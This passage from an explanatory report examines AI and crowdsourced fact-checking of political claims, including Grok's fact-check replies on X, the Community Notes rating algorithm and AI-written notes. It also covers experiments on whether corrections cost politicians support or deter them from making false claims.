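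The main reason for the difference is probably accuracy. He and colleagues note that ChatGPT in the earlier study labelled only 15% of true headlines as true. Their own chatbots, which could search the web, got 80–91% of true headlines right. People in both studies followed wrong verdicts, but those in the earlier study saw far more wrong or uncertain ones.

The studies' designs also differed in ways that may make the newer chatbots look more effective. In the newer study, He and colleagues asked the same people to rate each headline before and after using the chatbot, which may have hinted that they should change their answers. DeVerna and colleagues compared separate groups. He and colleagues also required everyone to ask the chatbot a question, which gave people a reason to read its answer, and measured trust straight afterwards. Improved models can explain why AI verdicts now help, but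 how much they help in everyday use is less certain.

### Asking a chatbot on X

X has become the largest trial of AI fact-checking, although nobody designed it as one. Since March 2025, users have been able to tag Grok under any post and ask "is this true?" The chatbot replies publicly, usually within seconds. That question was the most common message Grok received over the following six months, according to the news site Indicator.

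Renault and colleagues collected English-language requests for fact-checks made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Wack and Warren give the study's later count as 1,555,275 requests. Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. People may therefore seek out a checker they expect to be on their side, as most participants did when He and colleagues gave them a choice. In Renault and colleagues' data, supporters of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans than by Democrats, and both chatbots were more likely to rate the Republicans' posts inaccurate.

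Renault and colleagues also made the comparison described earlier, in which Grok-3 agreed with hired professionals almost as often as the professionals agreed with one another. In an earlier version of their study, based on 100 posts, Grok's public replies matched the professionals' ratings 54.5% of the time, significantly less than the 64.0% agreement among the professionals. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed directly did better than the bot that answered users on X. A supplier's test results may therefore not apply to the product the public sees.

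Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts that both had checked. On 13.6%, one rated the post "true" and the other "false". DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts and found that Grok gave wrong and conflicting answers about the fighting as news broke. These results are for 2025 models. Newer ones are more accurate, but a model can't retrieve evidence that nobody has published yet.

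Wack and Warren looked at 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts to be true. Users are evidently not just looking for lies, and a service that only corrected falsehoods would not help them with about half of these posts. But most of Grok's answers were hard to check, because only 30.4% named or linked to a source. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence.

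Few people seem to read Grok's answers on X. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months on the platform. Users asked Grok to verify something in about 18% of them and asked for information in another 37%. They found that Grok's replies rarely reached anyone except the person who had asked, and that 76.8% of users called on Grok only once. Each answer appears in the thread below a post, and most people who see the post in their feed will never open that thread.

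X therefore has very high *p*, the chance that somebody checks a claim, but low *v*. A politician with millions of followers has little to fear from an answer that a few dozen people read. The person who asked may still benefit, and even an obscure check may sometimes affect the politician's reputation if a journalist or rival finds and publicises it.

### How Community Notes chooses what to show

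X has another fact-checking system, Community Notes, whose verdicts appear directly under the post for everyone to see. Volunteers write short notes with sources on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate how helpful each note is. X shows a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

The software measures this by fitting a model to all the ratings. In simplified form, the model is

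**rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)**

The software estimates each rater's viewpoint from the notes they have rated helpful in the past, without data on which party they support. These estimates closely follow the left–right divide in politics. The last term accounts for approval that comes from raters agreeing with a note's politics. X decides whether to show the note based on the helpfulness term, which captures the remaining approval.

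Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes. On the first note, 90% of the left and 10% of the right say "helpful", giving it 74 votes. On the second, 70% of each side say so, giving it 70. A simple vote would favour the first note. The model would attribute the first note's lead to its slant and score it at roughly 50%, the midpoint between the two sides, so the second note would win with 70%.

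The model also pulls every note's helpfulness score towards zero, and it takes several favourable ratings to overcome this. In practice a note needs about ten ratings before it can appear. This keeps X from displaying notes that only a few friends have approved, but it delays the notes that do appear, and most never qualify. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, found that X had displayed only 10.1% of notes. Wack and Warren found a displayed note on 3.3% of the posts that users had asked Grok about.

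The rules also prevent X from displaying notes that confirm a post. Volunteers still wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample. These notes could have reassured people who doubted true claims, but only other volunteers could read them.

Published notes seem fairly reliable, at least on Covid-19 and vaccines. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a study of notes on those subjects judged 97% of them entirely accurate. Notes also persuade people. *Trust the crowd* found that crowdsourced checks reduced confidence in misinformation as much as expert checks did. YouTube, Meta and TikTok have introduced or tested similar systems.

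### What a displayed note does to a post

Chuai and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences to estimate how notes affect the spread of posts. They matched posts that received a displayed note with similar posts that did not, and compared how reposts changed in each group after the note appeared. The analysis covered 40,968 posts, drawn from 237,677 that volunteers had written notes on between October 2022 and June 2024.

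Displayed notes reduced later reposts by 62.0% on average, and the effect grew from 38.6% in the first hour to 68.2% in the twelfth. The two groups had followed similar trends in the hours before the note, which makes it more likely that the note caused the drop. Another study found a 46% reduction, according to Miller and colleagues, so the effect is large but its exact size is uncertain.

The reduction was smaller for accounts with many followers (55.8%) than for those with few (69.2%), which suggests that well-known politicians would lose somewhat less than ordinary users. Authors also became more likely to delete a post after a note appeared on it, but this doesn't show whether they post fewer misleading claims afterwards.

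Most notes arrived too late to prevent much of the spread. The median delay between a post and its displayed note was 18.1 hours, but half of the reposts these posts received in their first 36 hours came within the first 6.25 hours. The table gives a rough idea of what faster notes could achieve. It assumes that a post receives half of its remaining reposts every 6.25 hours, and that a note always reduces later reposts by 62%.

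| Note appears after | Reposts still to come | Reduction in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Nearly 100% | 62% |
| 1 hour | 90% | 55% |
| 6.25 hours | 50% | 31% |
| 18.1 hours | 13% | 8% |

The true advantage of speed may be even greater. Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced later reposts by 68.0% when displayed four to eight hours after a post, compared with 46.1% when displayed after 20 to 24 hours. Many people share debate clips the same evening, so an automated verdict that appeared within a minute could reach nearly everyone who sees the clip.

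### Notes written by AI

In September 2025 X began letting outside developers run AI systems that write Community Notes. These notes are labeled as AI-written. Human volunteers still rate them, and the same algorithm as for human-written notes decides whether to display them.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer for three months from November 2025. It searched the web and X, decided whether it had enough evidence, and wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings by 42,521 volunteers. The raters were ordinary contributors to Community Notes, not paid participants, so this is better evidence of public acceptance than most experiments provide.

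Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 100. Left-leaning raters favoured the AI notes by about as much, but right-leaning raters scored the two almost equally. Volunteers tended to describe the AI notes as better sourced and more neutrally worded. The AI notes did especially well on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources exist, but had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

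Despite these ratings, X displayed only 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. AI writers could work on a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The typical AI note received 22 ratings and the typical human note received 51, and the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes had significantly higher helpfulness scores. Slightly more of them would also have qualified for display, but that difference could be due to chance.

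X's own AI note writer has largely overcome the problem of arriving late. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for X's owner, reported its results for June 2026. Its note came first on 60% of the posts where it and another writer both proposed notes. It wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X displayed, so its notes were about one and a half times as likely to be displayed as notes by other writers, human or AI. This isn't a clean comparison of writing quality, because the system chooses posts that seem likely to earn a displayed note and deletes its own notes when early ratings are poor.

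AI notes have mostly added to human work instead of replacing it. Of the posts with displayed notes, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. But AI may discourage some volunteers. Note submissions dropped substantially when Grok began answering questions on X in March 2025, according to *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, although the timing alone doesn't prove that Grok caused the drop.

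X limits how many notes an AI writer can propose according to its record. The writer's score is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by the total, leaving out notes that too few people have rated. A writer that scores 10% may propose 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% may propose 500. Human writers would average only about 1.4%, because volunteers rate 10.4% of their notes helpful and 9.0% unhelpful. A debate operator could use a similar rule, letting the software publish more verdicts without review as its record improves.

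The supply of human raters now limits the system more than the supply of notes. Of the notes not yet rated either helpful or unhelpful, 54% have fewer than ten ratings. In February 2026, X also began an experiment in which Grok drafts notes and revises them in response to volunteers' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, examined 19,146 versions of these notes and found that the feedback generally improved them. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context. But X displayed these notes less often than notes written by humans or AI alone, largely because too few people took part.

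A broadcaster can't wait hours for volunteers to rate a verdict, but it might apply the same principle by recruiting a panel before the debate. If 15 supporters of each party rated the software's draft verdicts on their phones, the system could display only the verdicts that both groups found helpful. The software in the earlier example would raise about 12 flags in a one-hour debate with 48 claims, so each panellist would rate about one every five minutes. Panellists might share a mistake or vote down accurate verdicts against their own candidate. A trial could measure both problems by having professional fact-checkers judge the same claims the next day.

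## Whether being corrected costs a politician support

A panel like that might make verdicts more credible, but viewers who accept that a claim is false can still vote for the politician who made it. Politicians have reason to fear voters' reaction to a check only if *c*, the support they would lose if the whole audience saw and accepted it, is well above zero. Most experiments have found no clear loss of support from a single correction of a famous politician.

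### Why belief and support can come apart

Suppose a voter in the invented governor's race scores both candidates out of 100 on everything she cares about, and gives the challenger 70 and the governor 40. She then reads in a caption that unemployment rose by half rather than doubling. She believes it, thinks the challenger was dishonest, and takes off five points. He still leads by 25, so her vote stays the same. Only voters who put him less than five points ahead would switch.

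A voter who sees the challenger corrected might not think less of him. She could decide that he made an honest mistake, that all politicians exaggerate, or that a 50% rise is bad enough to prove his point. The governor's firm supporters were never going to vote for the challenger, so he can't lose their votes. Any loss of support has to come from undecided voters and his own supporters.

### Corrections of Donald Trump

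In *Processing political misinformation*, Swire, Berinsky and colleagues (2017) showed 1,776 Americans four true and four false statements from Trump's campaign, including the false claim that vaccines cause autism. They ran the study in November 2015, when Trump still had 13 rivals for the Republican nomination. Some participants learned that Trump had made the statements, while others saw them without a source. Everyone then read short explanations of which statements were true and which were false, with evidence from sources such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Either immediately or a week later, they rated the statements again, along with their likelihood of voting for Trump.

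Belief in the false statements fell among Democrats, Republicans who supported Trump and Republicans who did not, although some of it returned within a week. If the corrections had damaged Trump, his support should have fallen further among people who knew the statements were his, but it did not. Swire and colleagues also found no clear link between how much his 323 Republican supporters changed their beliefs and how much they changed their voting intentions.

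They ran a second experiment in July 2016 with 960 people from a more representative sample. After the corrections, Trump's Republican supporters rated themselves 0.21 points less likely to vote for him on a scale from 0 to 10, while other Republicans became 0.44 points more likely. Regression to the mean could have produced both changes, because the researchers had sorted Republicans into supporters and non-supporters by their first answers to the same question. This time they had no group that saw the statements without Trump's name, so they couldn't tell whether the increase among other Republicans was regression to the mean or a backlash against the corrections.

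Both experiments used equal numbers of true and false statements, so participants learned that Trump had been right as often as wrong. The confirmations may have offset any support he lost from the corrections.

Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, avoided that problem by testing corrections alone. In September 2016, they gave 1,203 people from a polling company's panel and 2,983 Mechanical Turk workers one of five articles each. One was about birdwatching, and the other four described Trump's convention speech, in which he had suggested that violent crime was rising. Three of these four added FBI figures showing a long decline, and two of those three also quoted his campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, disputing the figures.

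In the polling panel, Trump supporters who read his claim alone averaged 4.17 out of 5 in their belief that crime had risen, compared with 3.31 for those whose article included the figures. Manafort's rebuttals did not cancel the correction's effect. But the fact-check lowered supporters' ratings of Trump on a five-point favourability scale by only 0.10 points in the polling panel and 0.21 among the Mechanical Turk workers. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

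Trump's supporters rated the article as significantly less fair when it contained the fact-check, and those in the polling panel also rated federal crime statistics as less accurate. They accepted the correction but seem to have held it against the people who delivered it. A broadcaster should therefore measure trust in the broadcaster as well as support for the candidates.

The second study took place on the night of the first presidential debate of 2016. Nyhan and colleagues asked 1,546 people to watch the debate and afterwards showed them Trump's claim that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. Half also read that unemployment had fallen in both states and that each had gained 70,000 jobs in a year. This made Trump's supporters less likely to think that unemployment had risen, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale.

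Five days later, his supporters who had read the fact-check were less inclined to say he had won the debate, by about 15 points on a 0-to-100 scale, but their intention to vote for him was only one point lower. Wintersieck's experiment with on-screen banners also found that fact-checks changed opinions of who had won. Voters can evidently judge a candidate's debate performance harshly without changing sides.

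The estimate for voting intention has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the study rules out a large loss of votes but not a small one. A small loss can decide a close election, since a candidate who leads by 51% to 49% would lose if one supporter in 50 switched to the opponent. If 92% of supporters would otherwise stay loyal, an experiment would need about 3,200 supporters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point drop, and the last stage of the debate study had 527 participants in total. Both research teams also excluded uncommitted people from their main analyses, although such voters may be the easiest to sway.

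### Marine Le Pen's figures on immigration

A politician can also win votes with a false claim and keep them after it is corrected. In *Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics* (2020), Barrera, Guriev and colleagues surveyed 2,480 voters in March 2017, a month before the first round of the French presidential election. They chose five regions where the far right was strong and randomly divided the participants into four groups.

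One group read statements by Marine Le Pen, the far-right candidate. She had said that 99% of the refugees in pictures she had seen were men, and that men who left their families behind were coming for money, not fleeing persecution. She had also said that only 5% of foreigners arriving in France had a work contract, leaving the nation to take care of the rest. A second group read the same statements followed by official figures. The UN refugee agency estimated that 58% of migrants crossing the Mediterranean in 2015 were men, and the French statistics institute found that about 45% of immigrants were working, compared with 51% of the rest of the population. A third group read only the official figures, and a control group read nothing.

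The table shows how the three groups that read something differed from the control group, in percentage points.

| What people read | Intend to vote for Le Pen | Think refugees come for economic reasons | Agree with Le Pen on immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Pen's statements | +5 | +13 | +5 |
| Her statements, then official figures | +5 | +7 | No clear change |
| Official figures only | +3 (could be chance) | No clear change | No clear change |

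In the control group, 37% intended to vote for Le Pen. Her false claims raised that share by five points. People who read the official figures learned them well and trusted them more than hers. But the fact-check removed only about half of the claims' effect on beliefs about refugees' motives, and none of their effect on voting intentions.

The five-point gains are statistically significant only when the analysis accounts for how people voted in 2012, which makes the estimates more precise. Barrera and colleagues also measured voting intentions straight after the reading, and they expect the effects to shrink over time. The comparison between the first two groups is more reliable than these gains, and it shows no sign that the fact-check reduced Le Pen's support.

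Their main explanation is salience, or how much an issue is on people's minds. Le Pen was known for opposing immigration, so anything that made voters think about it, including a correction, could help her. The third group, which read the official figures but nothing by Le Pen, provides some evidence for this. The figures made immigration look less alarming than many had supposed, yet reading them significantly raised the intention to vote for her, by five points, among people who had overestimated immigrant unemployment.

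Learning the true figures probably also reduced Le Pen's support, because people in the control group who overestimated how bad the situation was were more likely to favour her. The two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out. Voters may also have found her statements more moderate than they expected, but that can't explain why the figures alone raised her support among some people.

Salience is a small worry for a live caption because the candidate has already raised the subject. The second group heard about immigration twice and supported Le Pen no more than the first did. Salience is a bigger worry when a broadcaster sends a fact-check to people who missed the debate. If all the false claims in a morning-after summary are about one candidate's favourite issue, the summary could draw thousands of new readers' attention to that issue.

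### What the summary of a record changes

Each of these experiments corrected a handful of claims. A voter who learns that one statement was false still doesn't know how often the politician says false things, because fact-checkers look for false claims and even a careful speaker will eventually make one.

A single fact-check reveals little about how careful a candidate is, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a voter thinks a candidate is equally likely to be careful, with each claim having a 10% chance of being false, or careless, with a 50% chance. The candidate makes 20 claims, and a newsroom publishes a fact-check of one false claim if it finds any. A careful candidate would make at least one false claim 88% of the time, and a careless candidate almost always would. The fact-check should therefore raise the voter's estimate that the candidate is careless from 50% to just 53%. If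 the newsroom instead reported that 10 of the 20 claims were false, the voter could be almost certain that the candidate was careless.

In *Counting the Pinocchios*, Agadjanian, Bakhru and colleagues (2019) ran three survey experiments on two prominent elected officials, comparing the effect of a negative rating of one statement with that of a summary of fact-checkers' ratings of the politician over time. The summaries had a larger effect on how accurate people thought the politician's statements were and how favourably they viewed the politician. They also report that members of the politician's own party were not consistently more resistant than supporters of the other party.

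This is good evidence that corrections can make voters view a politician somewhat less favourably, though not necessarily enough to change their vote. The voter who scored the candidates 70 and 40 could take 20 points off the first for a bad record and still prefer that candidate.

Most politicians don't have a fact-checking record to summarise. The Duke Reporters' Lab found that home-state news media had checked 16 of the 100 US senators. Checkers had covered 33 of the 435 US representatives and 47 of the 7,386 state legislators. Human fact-checkers are unlikely to check the rest, since more than 30 projects stopped publishing in 2025 and only ten started, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab (2026).

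Automated checking could supply the missing totals cheaply. These totals would also be fairer than those from a newsroom's archive, because software that rates every checkable claim also counts the true ones.

An automated total would still be unreliable after one debate. If a debate contains 48 claims, each of two candidates makes about 24. If 20% of a candidate's claims are false in the long run, the share in one debate could easily range from 4% to 36%. Four debates would narrow that range to between 12% and 28%.

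False alarms create another problem, because they make honest and dishonest candidates look more alike. The checker that is right 90% of the time raises about 14 flags when 5 claims in 100 are false and 26 when 20 are, so a candidate who makes four times as many false claims gets fewer than twice as many flags. An operator that knows the checker's error rates can correct the totals with this formula:

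**estimated share of false claims = (share flagged − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)**

Again, *f* is the share of true claims that the checker flags, and *d* is the share of false claims that it flags. For the candidate with 14 flags, this gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%, which is correct. The correction works only if the error rates are the same for both candidates, so a biased checker would give one of them an undeserved record. An editor should review the flags before they are added to a total, because voters will probably take a record more seriously than one caption.

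### Followers after a Community Note

Survey answers may not match what people do. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (Bobek and Pröllochs, 2025) examined whether people on X unfollow a politician after a Community Note. The study covered 3,516 posts by 2,142 accounts between March and September 2024. It used difference-in-differences to compare daily follower growth after X displayed a note with growth for posts whose notes X had not displayed, or had not displayed yet.

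The notes changed daily follower growth by 0.01 percentage points on average, with a plausible range from −0.14 to +0.16. A loss of 0.14 points a day for two weeks would leave an account with about 2% fewer followers than otherwise, so the study rules out a mass departure. The study found no loss for political posts either. Large accounts grew slightly more slowly when a note appeared on the day of the post, but this result did not hold up when Bobek and Pröllochs analysed total follower numbers.

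Many followers may never have seen the note. Earlier research that Bobek and Pröllochs cite found that a typical post gets half its views in its first 80 minutes, and most notes appear long after that. Faster AI notes would provide a better test of whether being corrected costs a politician support.

The researchers also excluded accounts with more than ten notes, so the study provides little evidence about the worst repeat offenders. Following a politician is a loose measure of support, because journalists and opponents do it too. Even so, people in other surveys have said they intend to unfollow those who spread misinformation, so an operator should be wary of polls in which voters promise to punish dishonesty.

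Bobek and Pröllochs suggest that platforms could show how often an account has been fact-checked. That would bring the summary format to X, but a raw count would make accounts that post often look worse than accounts that post rarely, even if their error rates were the same. The number of notes per thousand posts would be fairer, although volunteers probably check famous accounts more closely.

### Why voters punish so little

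Party loyalty can't be the whole reason voters stay with a politician who has been corrected. It fits the results from the 2016 general election, when abandoning a dishonest candidate meant helping the other party, which few people would accept over one wrong statistic. But when Swire and colleagues ran their first experiment, Trump's supporters could have moved to any of 13 other Republicans, and corrections still didn't push them away. Party loyalty should also have protected politicians from unfavorable summaries among members of their own party, but Agadjanian and colleagues did not consistently find this. Many voters may be attached to a particular candidate, or to what that candidate promises to do.

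Another possibility is that voters already discount what politicians say, so they learn nothing new from one more false claim. In a survey that Swire and colleagues cite, 91% of voters said that campaign information sometimes seemed misleading or false. But Trump's Republican supporters did not discount his words. They believed statements more, including false ones, when they knew he had made them. Democrats believed them less, but most had no support to withdraw. Supporters could still trust each statement while expecting a few to be wrong, in which case a single correction would not surprise them.

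Some voters may think that a false claim makes a true point. The French results partly fit this explanation, since many people learned that far fewer than 99% of the refugees were men and still concluded that refugees came for economic reasons. That can be rational, because the share of men is weak evidence about why people migrate. Nyhan and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in the crime experiment, but found no evidence that Trump's supporters who accepted the fall in crime explained it in ways that suited their politics, such as tougher policing.

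The remaining explanation is that a single correction is too weak to reduce a politician's support much. The larger effect of summaries and the calculation about careful and careless candidates both support this. If this were the main reason, showing people several corrections should reduce a politician's support more than showing them one.

The closest test of this is an experiment on trust in elections. *Fact-checking Trump's election lies can improve confidence in U.S. elections* (Bailard, Porter and Gross, 2022) describes an experiment run in October 2020 with a representative sample of 3,000 Americans. Some participants were shown six PolitiFact articles about Trump's claims of a rigged election and had to spend at least 30 seconds on each. Their confidence in the election rose by an average of about 2.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose by 6 points among strong Democrats and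 2 among independents, but did not change among strong Republicans. Voting records showed no effect on whether participants voted.

Bailard and colleagues did not measure support for Trump or include a group that read just one article. But their experiment suggests that more corrections are not enough to sway a politician's firmest supporters. Unlike a summary, six articles about one subject also don't show how often the speaker is wrong about everything else.

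Voters may care whether a politician's falsehoods are deliberate, as well as how many there are. *Fact-checking, reputation and political falsehoods in Italy and the US* examines almost 8,000 statements that fact-checkers rated between 2007 and 2018. Politicians were less likely to say false things in scripted or detailed statements, where a falsehood looks deliberate, and more likely to do so on issues where voters already trusted them. This is what politicians would do if they expected voters to punish deliberate lies more than slips. But scripts also give staff a chance to remove honest mistakes, so the pattern doesn't prove that politicians were avoiding punishment by voters. Le Pen's statements were vague enough to pass as exaggeration, and Barrera and colleagues leave open whether outright lies would have lost her more support.

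Weak corrections and strong attachments probably both contribute, but a running total addresses only the first. It would be most likely to change votes where attachments are weak, as in a party primary or a local race between little-known candidates. Nyhan and colleagues expect fact-checks to have larger effects in such races, but hardly any of the politicians in them have a record to total yet.

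## Whether politicians make fewer false claims after being checked

Even if few voters abandon a politician over a false claim, the politician may want to avoid being caught again, because journalists, donors and party leaders also read fact-checks. To find out whether checks change what politicians say, researchers have to track their later statements, and only a few teams have done so.

### How few politicians the checkers reach

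One difficulty is that most politicians have never faced a fact-check. *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* (Greene, Pisharody and colleagues, 2024) counted PolitiFact's checks of every member of Congress from 2018 to 2021. Most members had none, and a fifth of all members accounted for 90% of the checks. Senator Bernie Sanders had more than all the members from 22 states combined. Party leaders received about two more checks a year than otherwise similar members. PolitiFact checked Republicans and Democrats at about the same rate.

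Coverage is even thinner below the national level. When the Duke Reporters' Lab reviewed local fact-checking in the 2022 campaign, it found that fact-checkers had checked 19 of the 50 governors, 47 state legislators (0.6% of the total), and seven of the more than 1,400 mayors of cities with at least 30,000 people. At that rate, a legislator who served through 20 years like 2022 would have about a one in eight chance of being checked at least once. Iowa's governor, Kim Reynolds, had the most checked claims, with 28, but 20 of them came from two speeches. In Ohio's 13th congressional district, the two sides called each other's candidate a liar throughout the race, but no local newsroom in the state consistently checked political claims.

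The chance that somebody checks a claim, *p*, is therefore close to zero for most politicians. Their past behaviour is little evidence of what they would do if checks were common, so researchers have had to create the threat of being checked.

### Warning letters to state legislators

In 2012, Nyhan and Reifler tested the effect of warning state legislators about fact-checking. They randomly divided 1,169 legislators, from nine states where PolitiFact had a local partner, into three groups. Between August and October, they sent one group three letters warning that politicians who lie "put their reputations and careers at risk" if exposed. In the letters, they noted that PolitiFact operated in the state and asked whether legislators would lose their seats over false statements. They also enclosed two "Pants on Fire" articles from Georgia, balanced by party.

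A placebo group received letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of legislators' statements. This was meant to test whether simply knowing that somebody is watching makes people more careful. The remaining legislators received no letter.

Nyhan and Reifler then counted how many legislators got a PolitiFact rating of "half true" or worse before election day, and how many had a specific claim questioned in a news article or blog post. A research assistant who didn't know which legislators had received which letters searched for the legislators' names near words such as "mislead" and "exaggerate".

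| Group | Legislators | Bad PolitiFact rating | Claim questioned in the media | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning letters | 392 | 4 | 1 | 5 (1.3%) |
| Placebo letters or no letters | 777 | 14 | 8 | 22 (2.8%) |

If the warnings had made no difference, about 11 of the 392 legislators would have drawn criticism instead of five, so the result depends on about six people. Nyhan and Reifler report a one-sided *p*-value of .028 for the combined measure, which means that chance alone would produce a reduction at least this large about 3% of the time. A two-sided test, which also allows that the letters could have made things worse, would double that to nearly 6%. The effect on PolitiFact ratings alone was not statistically significant (one-sided *p* = .125). Only 26 legislators across all three groups received any PolitiFact rating during the campaign.

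The comparison group combined legislators who received placebo letters with legislators who received nothing. The supplementary results imply that about 14 of the 22 criticised legislators in this group had received placebo letters and about eight had received nothing. Nyhan and Reifler combined the two because the difference between them could be due to chance, and it is hard to see why a neutral letter would make anyone less accurate. But someone deciding whether to send warnings would want to compare them with sending nothing. Five legislators who were sent warnings were criticised, compared with about eight who were sent nothing, and chance could easily produce that difference.

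The warnings had no clear effect on the number of news articles about the legislators or on the size of their websites, so there is no clear sign that fewer of them drew criticism because they had stopped talking to the press. They may still have made fewer specific claims, which Nyhan and Reifler did not measure.

The letters could also have had a larger effect on the legislators who read them than the averages show, because the averages include any who didn't. Nobody knows how many read them, but if only half did, the effect on those who did would be twice the average. Legislators sent warnings were less likely to return an enclosed postcard than those sent placebo letters (21% against 34%), so some may have read the warning and disliked it.

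The letters probably exaggerated legislators' risk of being fact-checked. They described the enclosed articles as the kind of coverage a legislator might expect after a false claim, but PolitiFact rated only about one legislator in 45 that autumn. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how politicians behave when they believe checks are likely than of the effect of PolitiFact's normal work. An automated system could make checks as likely as the letters implied. But it could also make the warning less alarming over time, if legislators saw colleagues with bad ratings keep their seats.

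University of Macau's *Fact-checking as a deterrent?* (2023) summarises a talk by Siyuan Ma about a later attempt to repeat the experiment, using a similar treatment based on a new partnership between local media and fact-checking organisations. The researchers assessed the accuracy of legislators' Twitter posts around Donald Trump's first impeachment trial. They found "limited evidence" of any effect, even among legislators in places the partnership covered.

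This experiment differed from the first. The researchers assessed the posts themselves instead of relying on journalists to notice false ones, which is a better measure. But an impeachment trial is a hard test of deterrence, because legislators have strong reasons to repeat their party's version of events. Together, the two experiments suggest that a warning might help in an ordinary campaign, but they don't establish that it does.

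### Random checks of Italian MPs

A fact-checking system would publish checks, not just warn politicians about them. *Fact-Checking Politicians* (Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio, 2026) tested real checks with Pagella Politica, Italy's leading fact-checking organisation. The study followed 55 middle-ranking members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021 and collected all their public statements from four news agencies.

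Fact-checkers normally choose what to check, which makes their effect hard to measure. They may pick a politician in the middle of a scandal, who would have become more careful anyway. The researchers therefore let chance decide. In each of ten weeks, they followed the same steps:

1. Software picked out the checkable statements from the previous week, and Pagella Politica's staff identified the incorrect ones.
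2. The researchers randomly chose one politician from those who had made an incorrect statement, then one of that politician's incorrect statements.
3. Pagella Politica checked the statement in its usual way and published the result on Monday.
4. It posted two tweets that tagged the politician, who would therefore probably notice.

No politician could be chosen twice, and Pagella Politica agreed not to publish any other checks of the 55 politicians during the study. The researchers also paid for online ads about each check, aimed at the two postcodes around the Italian parliament. They wanted the other politicians to know about the checking, so that any difference would come from receiving a bad verdict rather than from learning that fact-checkers existed.

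Mattozzi and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare politicians who had been checked with those not yet checked or never checked. Before the checks began, the ten politicians made an average of 0.67 incorrect statements a week. A check reduced this by 0.38, or a little over half. The number of correct statements did not clearly change, though the estimate was imprecise.

The reduction lasted for up to eight weeks. The estimate for the eighth week includes only about half of the ten politicians, because the study ended too soon after the later checks.

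### How much of the drop the checks caused

Regression to the mean was still a problem with the random draw, because a politician could enter it only after making an incorrect statement. Those selected would probably have made fewer incorrect statements over the next few weeks even without a check.

Mattozzi and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each checked politician with others in the same week's draw who had also just made an incorrect statement but, by chance, were not picked. This lowered the estimated effect from 0.38 to 0.27 fewer incorrect statements a week. A reduction of 0.27 is 40% of the starting level.

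They also ran a placebo test. They pretended that Pagella Politica had checked a different politician from each week's draw, and estimated the effect of these imaginary checks for 1,100 combinations of politicians. If regression to the mean explained the whole estimate, the imaginary checks would have appeared to work as well as the real ones. On average they appeared less than half as effective, and no combination matched the real result. Regression to the mean therefore seems to explain some of the original estimate, but not most of it. A reduction of 0.2 to 0.3 incorrect statements a week is more plausible than 0.38.

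Ten politicians is a very small sample, however, and two of them account for much of the result. Both had received a bad verdict in the year before the study. The published figures imply that these two each made about one fewer incorrect statement a week, compared with about 0.2 fewer for each of the other eight, so the pair contributed more than half of the total reduction. The figures also imply that one of the two made seven incorrect statements in a single week before the checks began, out of 20 that all ten politicians made in three weeks. A single unusual week may therefore have strongly affected the average.

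Nine of the ten politicians belonged to parties the researchers classed as populist, compared with just over half of the other 45. This doesn't obviously bias the comparison within each week's draw, but other politicians might react differently.

Mattozzi and colleagues found the same pattern when they added a pilot study and an observational study, bringing the total to 86 politicians, 20 of whom had received a bad verdict. The added data make a fluke less likely, though 20 checked politicians is still a small number. The observational study also lacked the random draw, so it can't separate the effect of a check from the fact-checkers' reasons for choosing a politician.

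### Why the checked politicians changed

An operator would want to know why the Italian politicians responded, because some reasons would be more likely than others to still apply under constant checking. Mattozzi and colleagues considered four possible reasons.

The study found little evidence that politicians became more careful because the check reminded them that fact-checkers were watching. The advertisements were supposed to remind everyone of this, but politicians whose advertisements attracted more attention did not consistently respond more. Party colleagues of the checked politicians also showed no change, although the study could have missed a large proportional drop because they made only about 0.06 incorrect statements a week to begin with and the margin of error was about 0.05 in either direction.

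If false claims are honest mistakes, a check might lead politicians to research their statements better. The researchers doubted this explanation for two reasons. First, politicians who had received a bad verdict in the previous year should already have learned the lesson, but they reacted at least as strongly as the others. That evidence comes from the two politicians described above. Second, better research should have led to more correct statements, and the number did not rise. But a politician who finds that a claim is wrong might simply drop it.

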